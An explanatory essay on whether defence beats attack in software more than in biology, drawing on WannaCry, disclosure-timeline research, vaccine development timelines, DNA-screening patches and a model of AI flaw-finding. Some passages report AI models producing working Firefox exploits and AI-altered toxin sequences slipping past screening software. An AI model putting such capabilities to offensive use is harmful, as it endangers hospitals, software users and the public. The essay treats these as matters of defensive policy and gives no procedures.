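# Attack and defence in cybersecurity and biology, and whether AI can patch software faster than attackers exploit it

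## Flaws, exploits and patches, and the order in which they appear

Computer security is largely a contest over mistakes in software. Large programs contain many mistakes, and some let an outsider make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as handing over files or locking the screen. Such a mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw. An *exploit* is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. A *patch*, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Attackers who want an exploit and defenders who want a patch must both start by finding the same mistake.

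AI models can now help either side with this work, but some AI researchers and policymakers think defenders have a better chance in software than in biology, because somebody can find a software flaw, fix it and copy the fix to every machine. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also drawn this comparison. But the WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier, because many machines still lacked the fix.

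### The life of one Windows flaw

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network. Microsoft eventually patched versions as far back as Windows XP, which went on sale in 2001, so the flaw was probably old.

What happens to a flaw depends heavily on who finds it and whom they tell. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes three practices. In direct disclosure, the finder and the software's vendor settle the matter privately. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw at once, perhaps without warning the vendor. In *coordinated disclosure*, the usual practice today, the finder reports the flaw privately, often through an intermediary, and the people responsible for the software get a fixed period to release a patch before the details are published. Those people are the company's engineers if the product is commercial,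 or the project's *maintainers* if it is open-source. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after the code and decide which changes to accept.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit for the Windows flaw, and somebody stole it, according to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. It is less clear how Microsoft learned of the flaw. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that the Shadow Brokers, the group that later leaked the exploit, had listed its tools in January, and that Microsoft thanked many outside researchers in March but named nobody for this fix. Observers guessed that the NSA had warned Microsoft only after the theft. A statement by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seemed to confirm this, according to Central Florida Public Media's *WannaCry ransomware Microsoft calls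 out NSA for stockpiling vulnerabilities* (2017).

The company released the patch, labelled *MS17-010*, on 14 March 2017. It fixed several related flaws, and the Australian security bulletin *ESB-2017.0661* (AusCERT, 2017) lists six CVE numbers for it. A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, numbered so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, counted 418,263 records in the catalogue on 3 November 2026. On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had 1,766 flaws on its list of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, which are flaws with a record of use in real attacks. CISA chooses its entries with US federal agencies in mind, so the true number of exploited flaws is higher, but most catalogued flaws have no recorded attack.

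A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. Computers with Windows Update switched on installed this one automatically, but the owners of other computers had to install it themselves. On 17 March, NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's public health service, the NHS, sent out an alert asking hospitals to apply the patch. The Shadow Brokers put the stolen tools on the internet on 14 April, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft had already patched most of the flaws they exploited, as it stated in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017). NHS Digital sent hospitals a second alert about the patch on 28 April.

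WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. It was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's data and demands payment, and it could spread between Windows machines without human help. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

The best single account of the damage is *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which checks the UK government's spending. It found disruption in at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and some other services. (An earlier version counted 81, and both figures circulate.) The ransomware locked devices at 34 of the 80. The other 46 had no reported infection, but some had shut down their systems as a precaution, and some could not reach records they shared with an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated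 19,494 appointments, and five hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The damage could have been worse, but on the first evening a security researcher found and triggered a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking any more machines.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March patch would have protected them. Only about 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches. The health department had no formal way of knowing whether trusts had acted on the alerts. Patching took time even in an emergency. By the evening of 14 May, two days into the outbreak, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches.

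### Two clocks

In a case like this one, the time an attacker needs runs from discovering the flaw to having a working exploit. The time defenders need runs from their own discovery of the flaw to having the patch installed. In that time, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it, and then the owner of each computer has to install it.

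The clocks need not start together. The NSA's had stopped, with a finished exploit, before Microsoft's engineers knew that they had anything to fix. For the makers of WannaCry the clock hardly ran at all, since the leak gave them an exploit ready-made. A leaked exploit serves every attacker who downloads it, whereas the defender's clock stops separately on each machine. CERT/CC's *CS Model Limitations* concedes as much about its own model, in which installation appears as a single event although it is really a gradual spread. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors coordinate disclosures.)

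A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is public. An *n-day* is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch, and that attackers can still use on machines without the patch. A zero-day can become an n-day. If the NSA used its exploit before 14 March, the flaw was then a zero-day, and the targets had no patch to install. By 12 May it was an n-day, and every victim on Windows 7 had had 59 days to install the patch.

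The harm can also grow after a flaw is disclosed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. The sample is small and rather old, but the pattern is easy to explain. An attacker with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, because each use risks giving it away. Disclosure removes that reason and lets many more attackers use the flaw.

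### Why the order decides who gets hurt

CERT/CC has worked out the possible orders formally. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* picks out six events that the parties to a disclosure (finders, vendors, coordinators and the owners who install fixes) can usually observe:

- the vendor learns of the flaw;
- a fix is ready;
- the fix is on the machine;
- the public learns of the flaw;
- an exploit becomes public;
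- somebody observes attacks.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but a vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can install a fix that does not exist. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* combines these constraints with two assumptions about who learns what from whom, which leaves 70 possible histories. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* then ranks the 70 by twelve preferences for one event to come before another. In the worst history, which meets none of the twelve, attacks come first and the vendor learns of the flaw only after the public does. In the best, the fix is installed before the public or attackers know of the flaw.

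The dates of the Windows flaw fit this scheme, counting only what the public could see. On a machine still unpatched on 12 May, the history meets nine of the twelve preferences. Microsoft knew of the flaw before the public did, and it had a fix ready before the leak and the outbreak. The three unmet preferences all concern installing the fix. On a machine patched in March, the history meets eleven, missing only the preference that the fix be installed before the public learns of the flaw, and WannaCry did not affect that machine. The vendor, flaw, exploit and attackers were the same in both cases.

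That last ideal is rarely achievable. A company that runs a service on its own servers can fix them without telling anyone. When the software runs on other people's computers, the vendor has to tell the owners that there is an update to install, and attackers can read the same announcement. If the vendor doesn't mention the flaw, owners may put off the update because it seems to have no purpose. CERT/CC warns that a fix released this way is far less likely to be widely installed.

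Fixes usually come before disclosure. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced the sequence for a few hundred flaws and found that the fix came before disclosure in 86% of cases and after it in 6%. The date of the first attack is much harder to establish, because attackers do not announce themselves and people easily mistake related events, such as the appearance of public exploit code, for the first attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) stresses that public exploit code is only loosely tied to real attacks, since many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked and many attacks use code that nobody publishes.

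Bonhomme and Dulaunoy ran into this problem. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates they took for first attacks were dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting the error cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Most of the remaining dates were still the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the attacks began. Of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, only 590 had dated evidence of a patch. All statistics on how fast attackers or defenders move depend on records like these.

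### What the offence-defence balance compares

The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The phrase comes from the study of war, where the political scientist Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to ask when states are likely to fight. The usual rule of thumb for a ground invasion is three attacking soldiers for every defender. Many people assume that attackers have the advantage in computing.

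Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the general claim that cyber operations favour the offence is close to meaningless. Slayton compares the value of the attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defence to the defender, minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and why, so the balance exists only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

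Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the US-Israeli computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Breaking into computers is often cheap, but sabotaging centrifuges required detailed knowledge of how the plant worked, most of which was not on any computer. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Both sides still valued the outcome at much more than they spent. An attacker who wants the result badly enough may go ahead despite the cost.

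WannaCry was a far cruder operation, but it supports Slayton's point, because no single figure for "the balance" describes all the machines it attacked. Automatic updates protected Windows 7 computers at almost no cost. But a hospital trust could not patch a scanner with Windows XP built into it, because the scanner's supplier controlled the software. The trust could only disconnect the scanner from the network and have staff move the results by hand.

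Slayton also argues that poor management has caused most failures of defence. The evidence from England is mixed. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, which supports Slayton's claim. But the National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and trusts' official leadership ratings. Those ratings are a weak test of the claim because they gave little weight to computer security.

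The most direct objection is Healey's (2021) *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*. Healey separates five scales for judging the balance, from a single computer to the whole internet, and places Slayton's work at the scale of one attacker against one defender. Healey argues that attackers have had the advantage on the largest scale for decades, because they can write an exploit once and use it against many targets. Healey compares reasoning from Stuxnet to studying the car industry by looking only at Rolls-Royce.

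WannaCry hit many targets, and Healey is surely right that its makers did not need a separate effort for each hospital. But Healey also names Windows Update as a defence that works on the same scale. It delivers one company's fix to a great many computers, and the argument that software favours the defender relies on that kind of copying. Healey and Slayton therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would want to know which attack and which targets before saying whether attacker or defender has the advantage, and Healey would also ask how many targets there are.

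All of this is hard to quantify. The health department could not tell the auditors what WannaCry had cost the NHS. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions earlier estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Lohn also notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to different things, including money, damage and inconvenience, and doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Lohn thinks it more useful to ask which way AI will shift the current balance.

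This raises two questions. The first is whether a defender who can find a flaw, fix it and copy the fix has an easier task, relative to the attacker, than a defender who has to protect people from a disease. The second is whether AI, which may shorten the time it takes to find a flaw, turn it into an exploit and write a patch, also shortens the rest of the defender's response, including the weeks in which a hospital has the patch available but has not installed it.

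## Why defence is harder in biology than in software

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that attackers have the advantage in biology because a pathogen (a disease-causing agent such as a virus) spreads without further effort from them. Defenders have to notice it and then organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely quickly, much of the harm comes before the response, and they are rarely that fast. For computers, Amodei sees "at least some hope" that defence could keep up with AI-assisted attack if people invest in it properly.

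That claim about software is modest. Amodei also expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat. His second reason for worrying about them less is that they are much less likely to kill people. If nobody can respond to a released pathogen in time, the main protection has to be keeping dangerous help away from attackers. Anthropic acts on this view. In August 2026 it announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a useful step in developing drugs. But the company keeps such abilities out of the general release of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

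### When publishing a flaw helps the defender

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain more carefully what makes software different. They ask when publishing a dangerous finding helps people who want to prevent harm more than it helps people who want to cause it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps attackers who have the skill to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will start looking for a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

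Almost all of these factors favour defence against software flaws. New flaws appear constantly, so attackers may well find one without reading about it. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates then deliver it to users, and the owner of a website can fix the site for every visitor at once. Some viruses are harder to defend against because nobody has found a good remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine after decades of research when they wrote.

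In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the locks of large buildings where one master key opens every door. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the locks with a different kind. People have to make and fit each new lock separately, so in this respect a door lock is more like a human body than a web browser.

AI probably changes who gains most from publication. The main worry in biology is that a model may help someone apply a published finding they could not have applied alone. In software, attackers who can find flaws with a model have less need to read about them, which strengthens the case for telling defenders.

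Shevlane and Dafoe, however, were asking whether AI researchers should publish their work, which is a narrower question than whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. They warned these researchers against assuming that lessons from software apply elsewhere. Publishing a software flaw can help defenders more than attackers even while attackers are breaking into computers every day.

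### Which asymmetries belong to biology

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tackled biology directly in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises the five asymmetries they describe:

- **Speed.** Pathogens multiply by themselves, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
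- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and the spending never ends.
- **Choice.** There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens. The attacker needs only one of them, and picks the time and place.
- **Failure.** Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again. For defenders, a single failure could be a catastrophe.
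- **Resources.** Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, and they do not have to work in secret.

Only the last favours the defender, and cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode it.

Much of this list also applies to computing. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the same problem in cyberspace, where defenders have a vast area to secure and attackers need to succeed only once. CNAS also fears that AI could help attackers more than defenders. WannaCry spread between computers much as a pathogen spreads between people, and a leaked exploit made it easy to build.

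So an inexpensive, self-spreading attack is possible in both fields. They differ more clearly in the cost of defence, because an extra copy of a patch costs almost nothing, while even the billionth dose of a vaccine needs a vial, a refrigerator and someone to inject it.

### From detection to delivery

COVID-19 is a favourable test case for defence in biology, because scientists produced the vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. The previous record was four years, according to GloPID-R's *The need for speed*.

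Scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech, which finished first, announced the results of their large trial on 9 November. The British regulator authorised their vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the release of the sequence. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) puts the toll by then at more than 65 million recorded cases and 1.6 million deaths. (CEPI is an international organisation that funds vaccine development.)

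The defender's task has the same five steps in both fields:

| Step | Software flaw | New virus |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anyone with the program can look for the flaw before an attack | Doctors usually notice the disease only after people fall ill |
| Design | Often a matter of weeks | Two days for Moderna's vaccine |
| Test | Run the altered program as often as necessary | Trials on volunteers, from March to November 2020 |
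| Produce | Copy a file | Equip factories and check every batch |
| Deliver | Send an automatic update, or ask owners to install it | Give each willing person an injection, often more than one |

Designing the vaccine took less time than writing many patches. Design is also the step that AI can shorten most easily, but in 2020 it took only two of the 326 days before authorisation. An AI model that designed a perfect vaccine in a minute would have brought authorisation forward by about two days.

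AI can do more for the rest if people prepare before the outbreak. CEPI thinks that combining the best practices from 2020 would cut the time to about 250 to 300 days. Its more ambitious target, the *100 Days Mission*, is to have a vaccine ready for first authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of the threat being recognised. The plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new virus, eight weeks to test it on people and one week for emergency approval. Even if AI eliminated the first and last steps, the eight weeks of testing would remain.

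Some of that testing time is spent waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond. A full immune response usually takes 14 to 21 days to appear, and more computing power can't speed it up. AI might still help indirectly. CEPI hopes researchers can find earlier signs in the blood that a vaccine will work, and that computer modelling can help identify those signs and predict whether a vaccine is toxic.

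The plan also saves time by accepting weaker evidence. Regulators would approve the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced an immune response, before anyone knew how well it prevented the disease. CEPI acknowledges the extra risk and wants regulators to assess it before a pandemic. A failed test of a software patch is much less serious than a failed vaccine trial, because an engineer can discard the broken copy of the software and try again the same afternoon.

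The hundred days end before most people can get the vaccine. CEPI's Melanie Saville told Healio (2022) that COVID-19 had killed about 200,000 people at 100 days, an eighth of the toll by the time the first vaccine arrived. But she added that the benefit of a faster vaccine would depend on how long it took to vaccinate the population. Factories have to make the doses, health workers have to give them, and people have to agree to take them. An automatic software update reaches a computer without anyone visiting it or asking its owner again.

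In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which coordinates the mission, judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) describes shrinking research budgets and a heavy dependence on a few funders. Jimmy Rosen, who runs READDI, which works on antiviral drugs, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem". Rosen has an interest in more funding, but the history of the COVID-19 vaccines supports his point. Better AI would mostly help with the science, but the slowest parts of the task are trials, manufacturing and persuasion.

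Detection may be an exception. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to help some states and groups develop more sophisticated weapons. Noticing an outbreak two weeks earlier would save more time than faster vaccine design could have saved in 2020. But a software defender can act even earlier, by finding the flaw before anyone has attacked.

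### Copying, redesign, reversal and death

"Biology is harder to defend" combines several different claims. The argument depends mainly on how quickly a defence can be copied. That speed varies with the kind of machine as well as the field, because software built into a medical scanner can be nearly as hard to fix as a physical lock.

Defenders can also redesign software. A company that keeps finding the same kind of mistake in a program can rewrite it so that such mistakes can no longer occur, although this is slow and expensive for a large program. AI can help, since the work is writing code. Nobody can rewrite the human body this way. Vaccination comes closest, but it prepares the immune system for only one pathogen or a few related ones, and health workers have to repeat it for every new generation.

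Another difference is that computers usually recover from an attack. The owner of a locked computer can wipe it and restore the data from a backup, if there is one. WannaCry even had a kill switch, which no known pathogen has. But some harm from cyberattacks is permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and the NSA could not take back its leaked tools.

Amodei's extreme case of irreversible harm is *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to break down mirror organisms, which could then spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all other life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. The uncertainty is large, and Amodei thinks only an AI model far more capable than those of January 2026 could speed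 this up much.

The number of deaths an attack could cause determines how many failures the defender can tolerate, though it has no bearing on which side is likely to win. A company that stops 99 attacks out of 100 may be doing well, since companies often lose computers to attackers and carry on, but a health service that stopped 99 releases of a pandemic virus out of 100 would still face a pandemic. This is why the point about failure on RAND's list matters more in biology, even though security engineers have the same complaint about their own work. It also means that biology could deserve more worry than software even if the two were equally easy to defend.

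### Patching a biological safeguard

Some defences in biology can spread as fast as a software patch. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, tested whether such software would recognise AI-altered versions of a known toxin. In the first tests, it failed to flag almost all of the altered sequences, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

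Horvitz and Wittmann then worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, developers of screening software and biosecurity organisations to write and distribute patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work like the originals, and missed about 3%. The team published its findings in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the patches. They borrowed the practice of patching before publishing from computer security, according to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025).

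These results all come from computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the altered toxins would have worked. Wittmann and colleagues also describe the initial performance more mildly than The Tech does, saying that not all of the tools could reliably detect the altered sequences.

Horvitz called the discovery the first biological "zero-day". Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because the team was looking for weaknesses before anybody had used them. The comparison with patching is closer. Horvitz imagined screening tools that update in the background as Windows does, which is possible because they are also software. The patch took ten months, which is slow for software and not much less than the first COVID-19 vaccine took. But by then the patch was already in use around the world, whereas when the vaccine was ready, its manufacturers and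 the health services still had most of their work to do.

Screening DNA orders only works at companies that do it. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no US federal rule required DNA companies to screen their orders, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled a test order that screening should have stopped. Screening also has to work before anyone releases a pathogen, because it can't help people who have already caught the disease. Many of the nine measures that RAND recommended in August 2026 have the same limit. Axios describes the nine as ways to control access to dangerous information and materials, detect early signs of misuse and deter attackers.

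### Why biological attacks are so rare

Criminals break into computers every day, while biological attacks hardly ever happen. This may seem odd if software is easier to defend than biology, because anyone judging by the number of attacks would conclude that biology was better defended.

The main reason for the difference is probably motive. Ransomware makes money and can be used repeatedly, whereas a pandemic brings in no ransom and may well infect the person who started it. A biological attack also takes considerable skill. Amodei suggests that people with that skill rarely want to kill at random, since someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo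 subway in 1995. None of these attackers used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks they were not able to obtain one.

Amodei fears that AI will give the skill to people who already have the motive. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas. But RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed.

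Amodei raises a better objection than most critics do: people who could carry out a biological attack might not want to. The work could take months, with or without an AI model's help, and many violent people lack the patience. Pathogens are also hard to aim at a chosen victim. Amodei replies that terrorists do sometimes prepare for a long time, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and that even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it is enough. That seems a good reason for precautions, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few people have been both able and willing to carry them out, but very little evidence of how well the defence would work against one.

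A broader argument from history is that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, whatever the technology. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet computer viruses and ransomware have not overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war have mostly fluctuated between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year since 1400, with no clear trend. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

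The amount of damage is a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. People put valuable things online only when they can protect them reasonably well. Without good encryption there would be much less commerce on the internet, and what remained might look just as safe. Cheap genome reading is also a weak test, because reading DNA was never the main obstacle. According to Amodei, attackers can now get materials more easily but still need an enormous amount of expertise, the obstacle AI might remove. A long-run average can also stay level through terrible decades, and a hundredfold rise in pandemic deaths would be a disaster even if the number later fell back.

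History gives a reason to distrust confident predictions of collapse. But the historical argument implies stability in both biology and software, so it doesn't help determine which is harder to defend.

### Where the contrast weakens

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues against treating either field as having a single balance between attack and defence. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls against its neighbours, one of which has a biological weapon but has never dared to use it because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would stop the disease from spreading back, so a purely defensive project makes the worst attack more likely. This is close to Slayton's argument about Stuxnet. The essay accepts, however, that the roles of attacker and defender are clear when a lone terrorist releases a pathogen. Amodei's argument is mostly about that case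 and is weaker when applied to rival states.

Physical protection is a more serious challenge to the contrast between biology and software. Masks and clean air can protect people from an airborne virus that nobody has identified yet. They don't have to be redesigned for each pathogen, and they can be in place before an attack. A country could therefore improve its defences by changing its buildings, even though it cannot redesign people's bodies. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, looked for measures of this kind against especially difficult biological threats. Researchers are also working on *far-UVC*, a band of ultraviolet light that might disinfect the air while people are in the room.

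Amodei supports this research but thinks expectations of biological defence should be limited for now. One difficulty is that people have to manufacture every mask and install every lamp, so physical protection spreads more slowly than a software patch. However, builders can take ten years to install lamps before an outbreak, whereas vaccine manufacturers have to work while a virus is already spreading. If governments paid for the lamps, Amodei's argument about speed would be much weaker for airborne diseases. AI would contribute little to this, except perhaps by improving the equipment.

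Preparedness might also deter attackers. According to RAND's report, people are less likely to attempt an attack they expect to fail. This should work best on governments and organised groups. It is less reliable against the disturbed individuals who worry Amodei, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

Some cyberattacks also endanger lives, which can weaken the contrast with biology. WannaCry diverted ambulances, and a long power cut in winter could kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. But Amodei claims only that cyberattacks are unlikely to kill as many people as biological attacks. This claim is reasonable because a pandemic keeps producing new victims as it spreads from person to person, whereas the danger from a cyberattack largely ends when engineers restore the system.

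Still, the hope for software depends on copying patches quickly and almost for free. This works worst in places like hospitals and power stations, which run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off or patch. Amodei's argument fits web browsers very well, but an attack on a browser alone is unlikely to kill anybody.

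## Finding flaws before attackers do

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, uses AI to search for flaws in the browser. Its engineers point an AI model at one part of the code, tell it that there is a bug there, and ask it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. If the test makes the browser misbehave, the bug is real.

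An attacker can do the same, because Firefox's code is public and the instruction works equally well for anyone. A better search tool therefore helps both sides, and it isn't obvious who gains more.

### When more searching helps the attacker

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) addresses this question with a simple formula. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw.

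Neither side can find more flaws than exist, so the attacker finds min(N, A), meaning the smaller of N and A, and the defender finds min(N, D). The defender fixes every flaw found, which leaves N − min(N, D). If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw in the attacker's hands is that remainder divided by N. The attacker's expected number of zero-days, here meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not, is therefore:

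min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a program has ten flaws and both sides search with an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws. The defender also finds two and misses eight, so each flaw the attacker finds has an 80% chance of being a zero-day. On average, the attacker therefore finds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. The table shows what happens as both sides search harder.

| Effort of each side | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
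|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 62% |
| 4 | 2.4 | over 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% | 90% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 62% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When attackers and defenders put in equal effort, the expected number of flaws the attacker can exploit rises until each side can find half of them, then falls to zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. The first half does little good because invaders can go around it, so the second half is worth far more.

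Garfinkel and Dafoe use only the expected number, but their assumptions also imply the chances in the last two columns, which are less comforting. Until the defender has found nearly all the flaws, searching does little to stop an attacker who needs just one zero-day. That attacker almost certainly has one after the defender has found eight flaws out of ten, and the chance is still 90% after nine.

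Some programs are less fragile. Mozilla points out that one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of protection in turn. A defender can therefore miss a few flaws and still be safe. If each side can find eight flaws, an attacker who needs two zero-days has a 62% chance of having them. If each side can find nine, the attacker has no chance, because only one flaw is left.

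The formula makes assumptions that real software doesn't meet. The one that favours the defender most is that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed. Suppose the defender finds eight flaws but fixes only four. An attacker who also finds eight then expects 8 × 6/10 = 4.8 usable flaws, which is three times as many as if the defender had fixed all eight and nearly double the worst figure in the table. A defender who finds flaws faster than engineers can patch them gets much less protection than the formula predicts.

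The formula also assumes that nobody adds flaws during the search. Programmers add code to a browser every week, some of it now written by AI, and new code brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this and say that defence wins decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their software's flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

The formula also makes a generous assumption about attackers, that they can exploit every flaw they find. In early 2026 this was far from true of most AI models. According to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, produced 181 working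 exploits. The assumption is becoming more accurate with each new model.

The remaining assumption, that the two sides search independently, could change the answer completely. If attacker and defender instead find flaws in exactly the same order and with equal effort, the attacker has no zero-days however much both search, because the defender has always found the same flaws. There is then no early period in which better tools help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated searches might overlap more than human ones in the flaws they find, and said that this would favour the defender. They had no data on whether the overlap was in fact greater.

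### Whether two searchers find the same flaws

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that defenders gain much by looking for flaws. He claimed that attackers have probably not found the flaws a defender finds, so fixing them takes almost nothing away from attackers. The formula gives the same result as long as the search is small. If a program has 10,000 flaws and the defender fixes 100 of them, an attacker loses on average one in every hundred flaws they would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery they knew of, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, supports Rescorla's claim but doesn't settle the matter.

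That evidence comes from before AI models could find many flaws. Human researchers favour different tools and different parts of a program, so it's not surprising if they rarely find the same flaws. Many people now ask a handful of AI models similar questions, so they may find the same flaws more often.

People who receive reports of security flaws have noticed different groups reporting the same ones. In April and May 2026, a mailing list for open-source security held a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. One participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that flaws found with AI "should be considered already publicly known". Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while the fixes were still secret. Greg KH (2026), who helps to maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, also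 saw different groups report the same issue within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

Another AI project had a similar share of duplicates. Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building an automated bug hunter, which found 126 vulnerabilities, according to PentesterLab (2026). The recipients rejected 14 of them as not applicable or merely informative. Of the remaining 112, a little under a third (35) were duplicates.

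Not everyone on the mailing list agreed. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), one person said they had sent about a dozen reports to a major project and heard nothing about duplicates. Another replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so silence is weak evidence that the reports were new. That seems right, and maintainers are better placed to know how common duplicates are because only they see everyone's reports.

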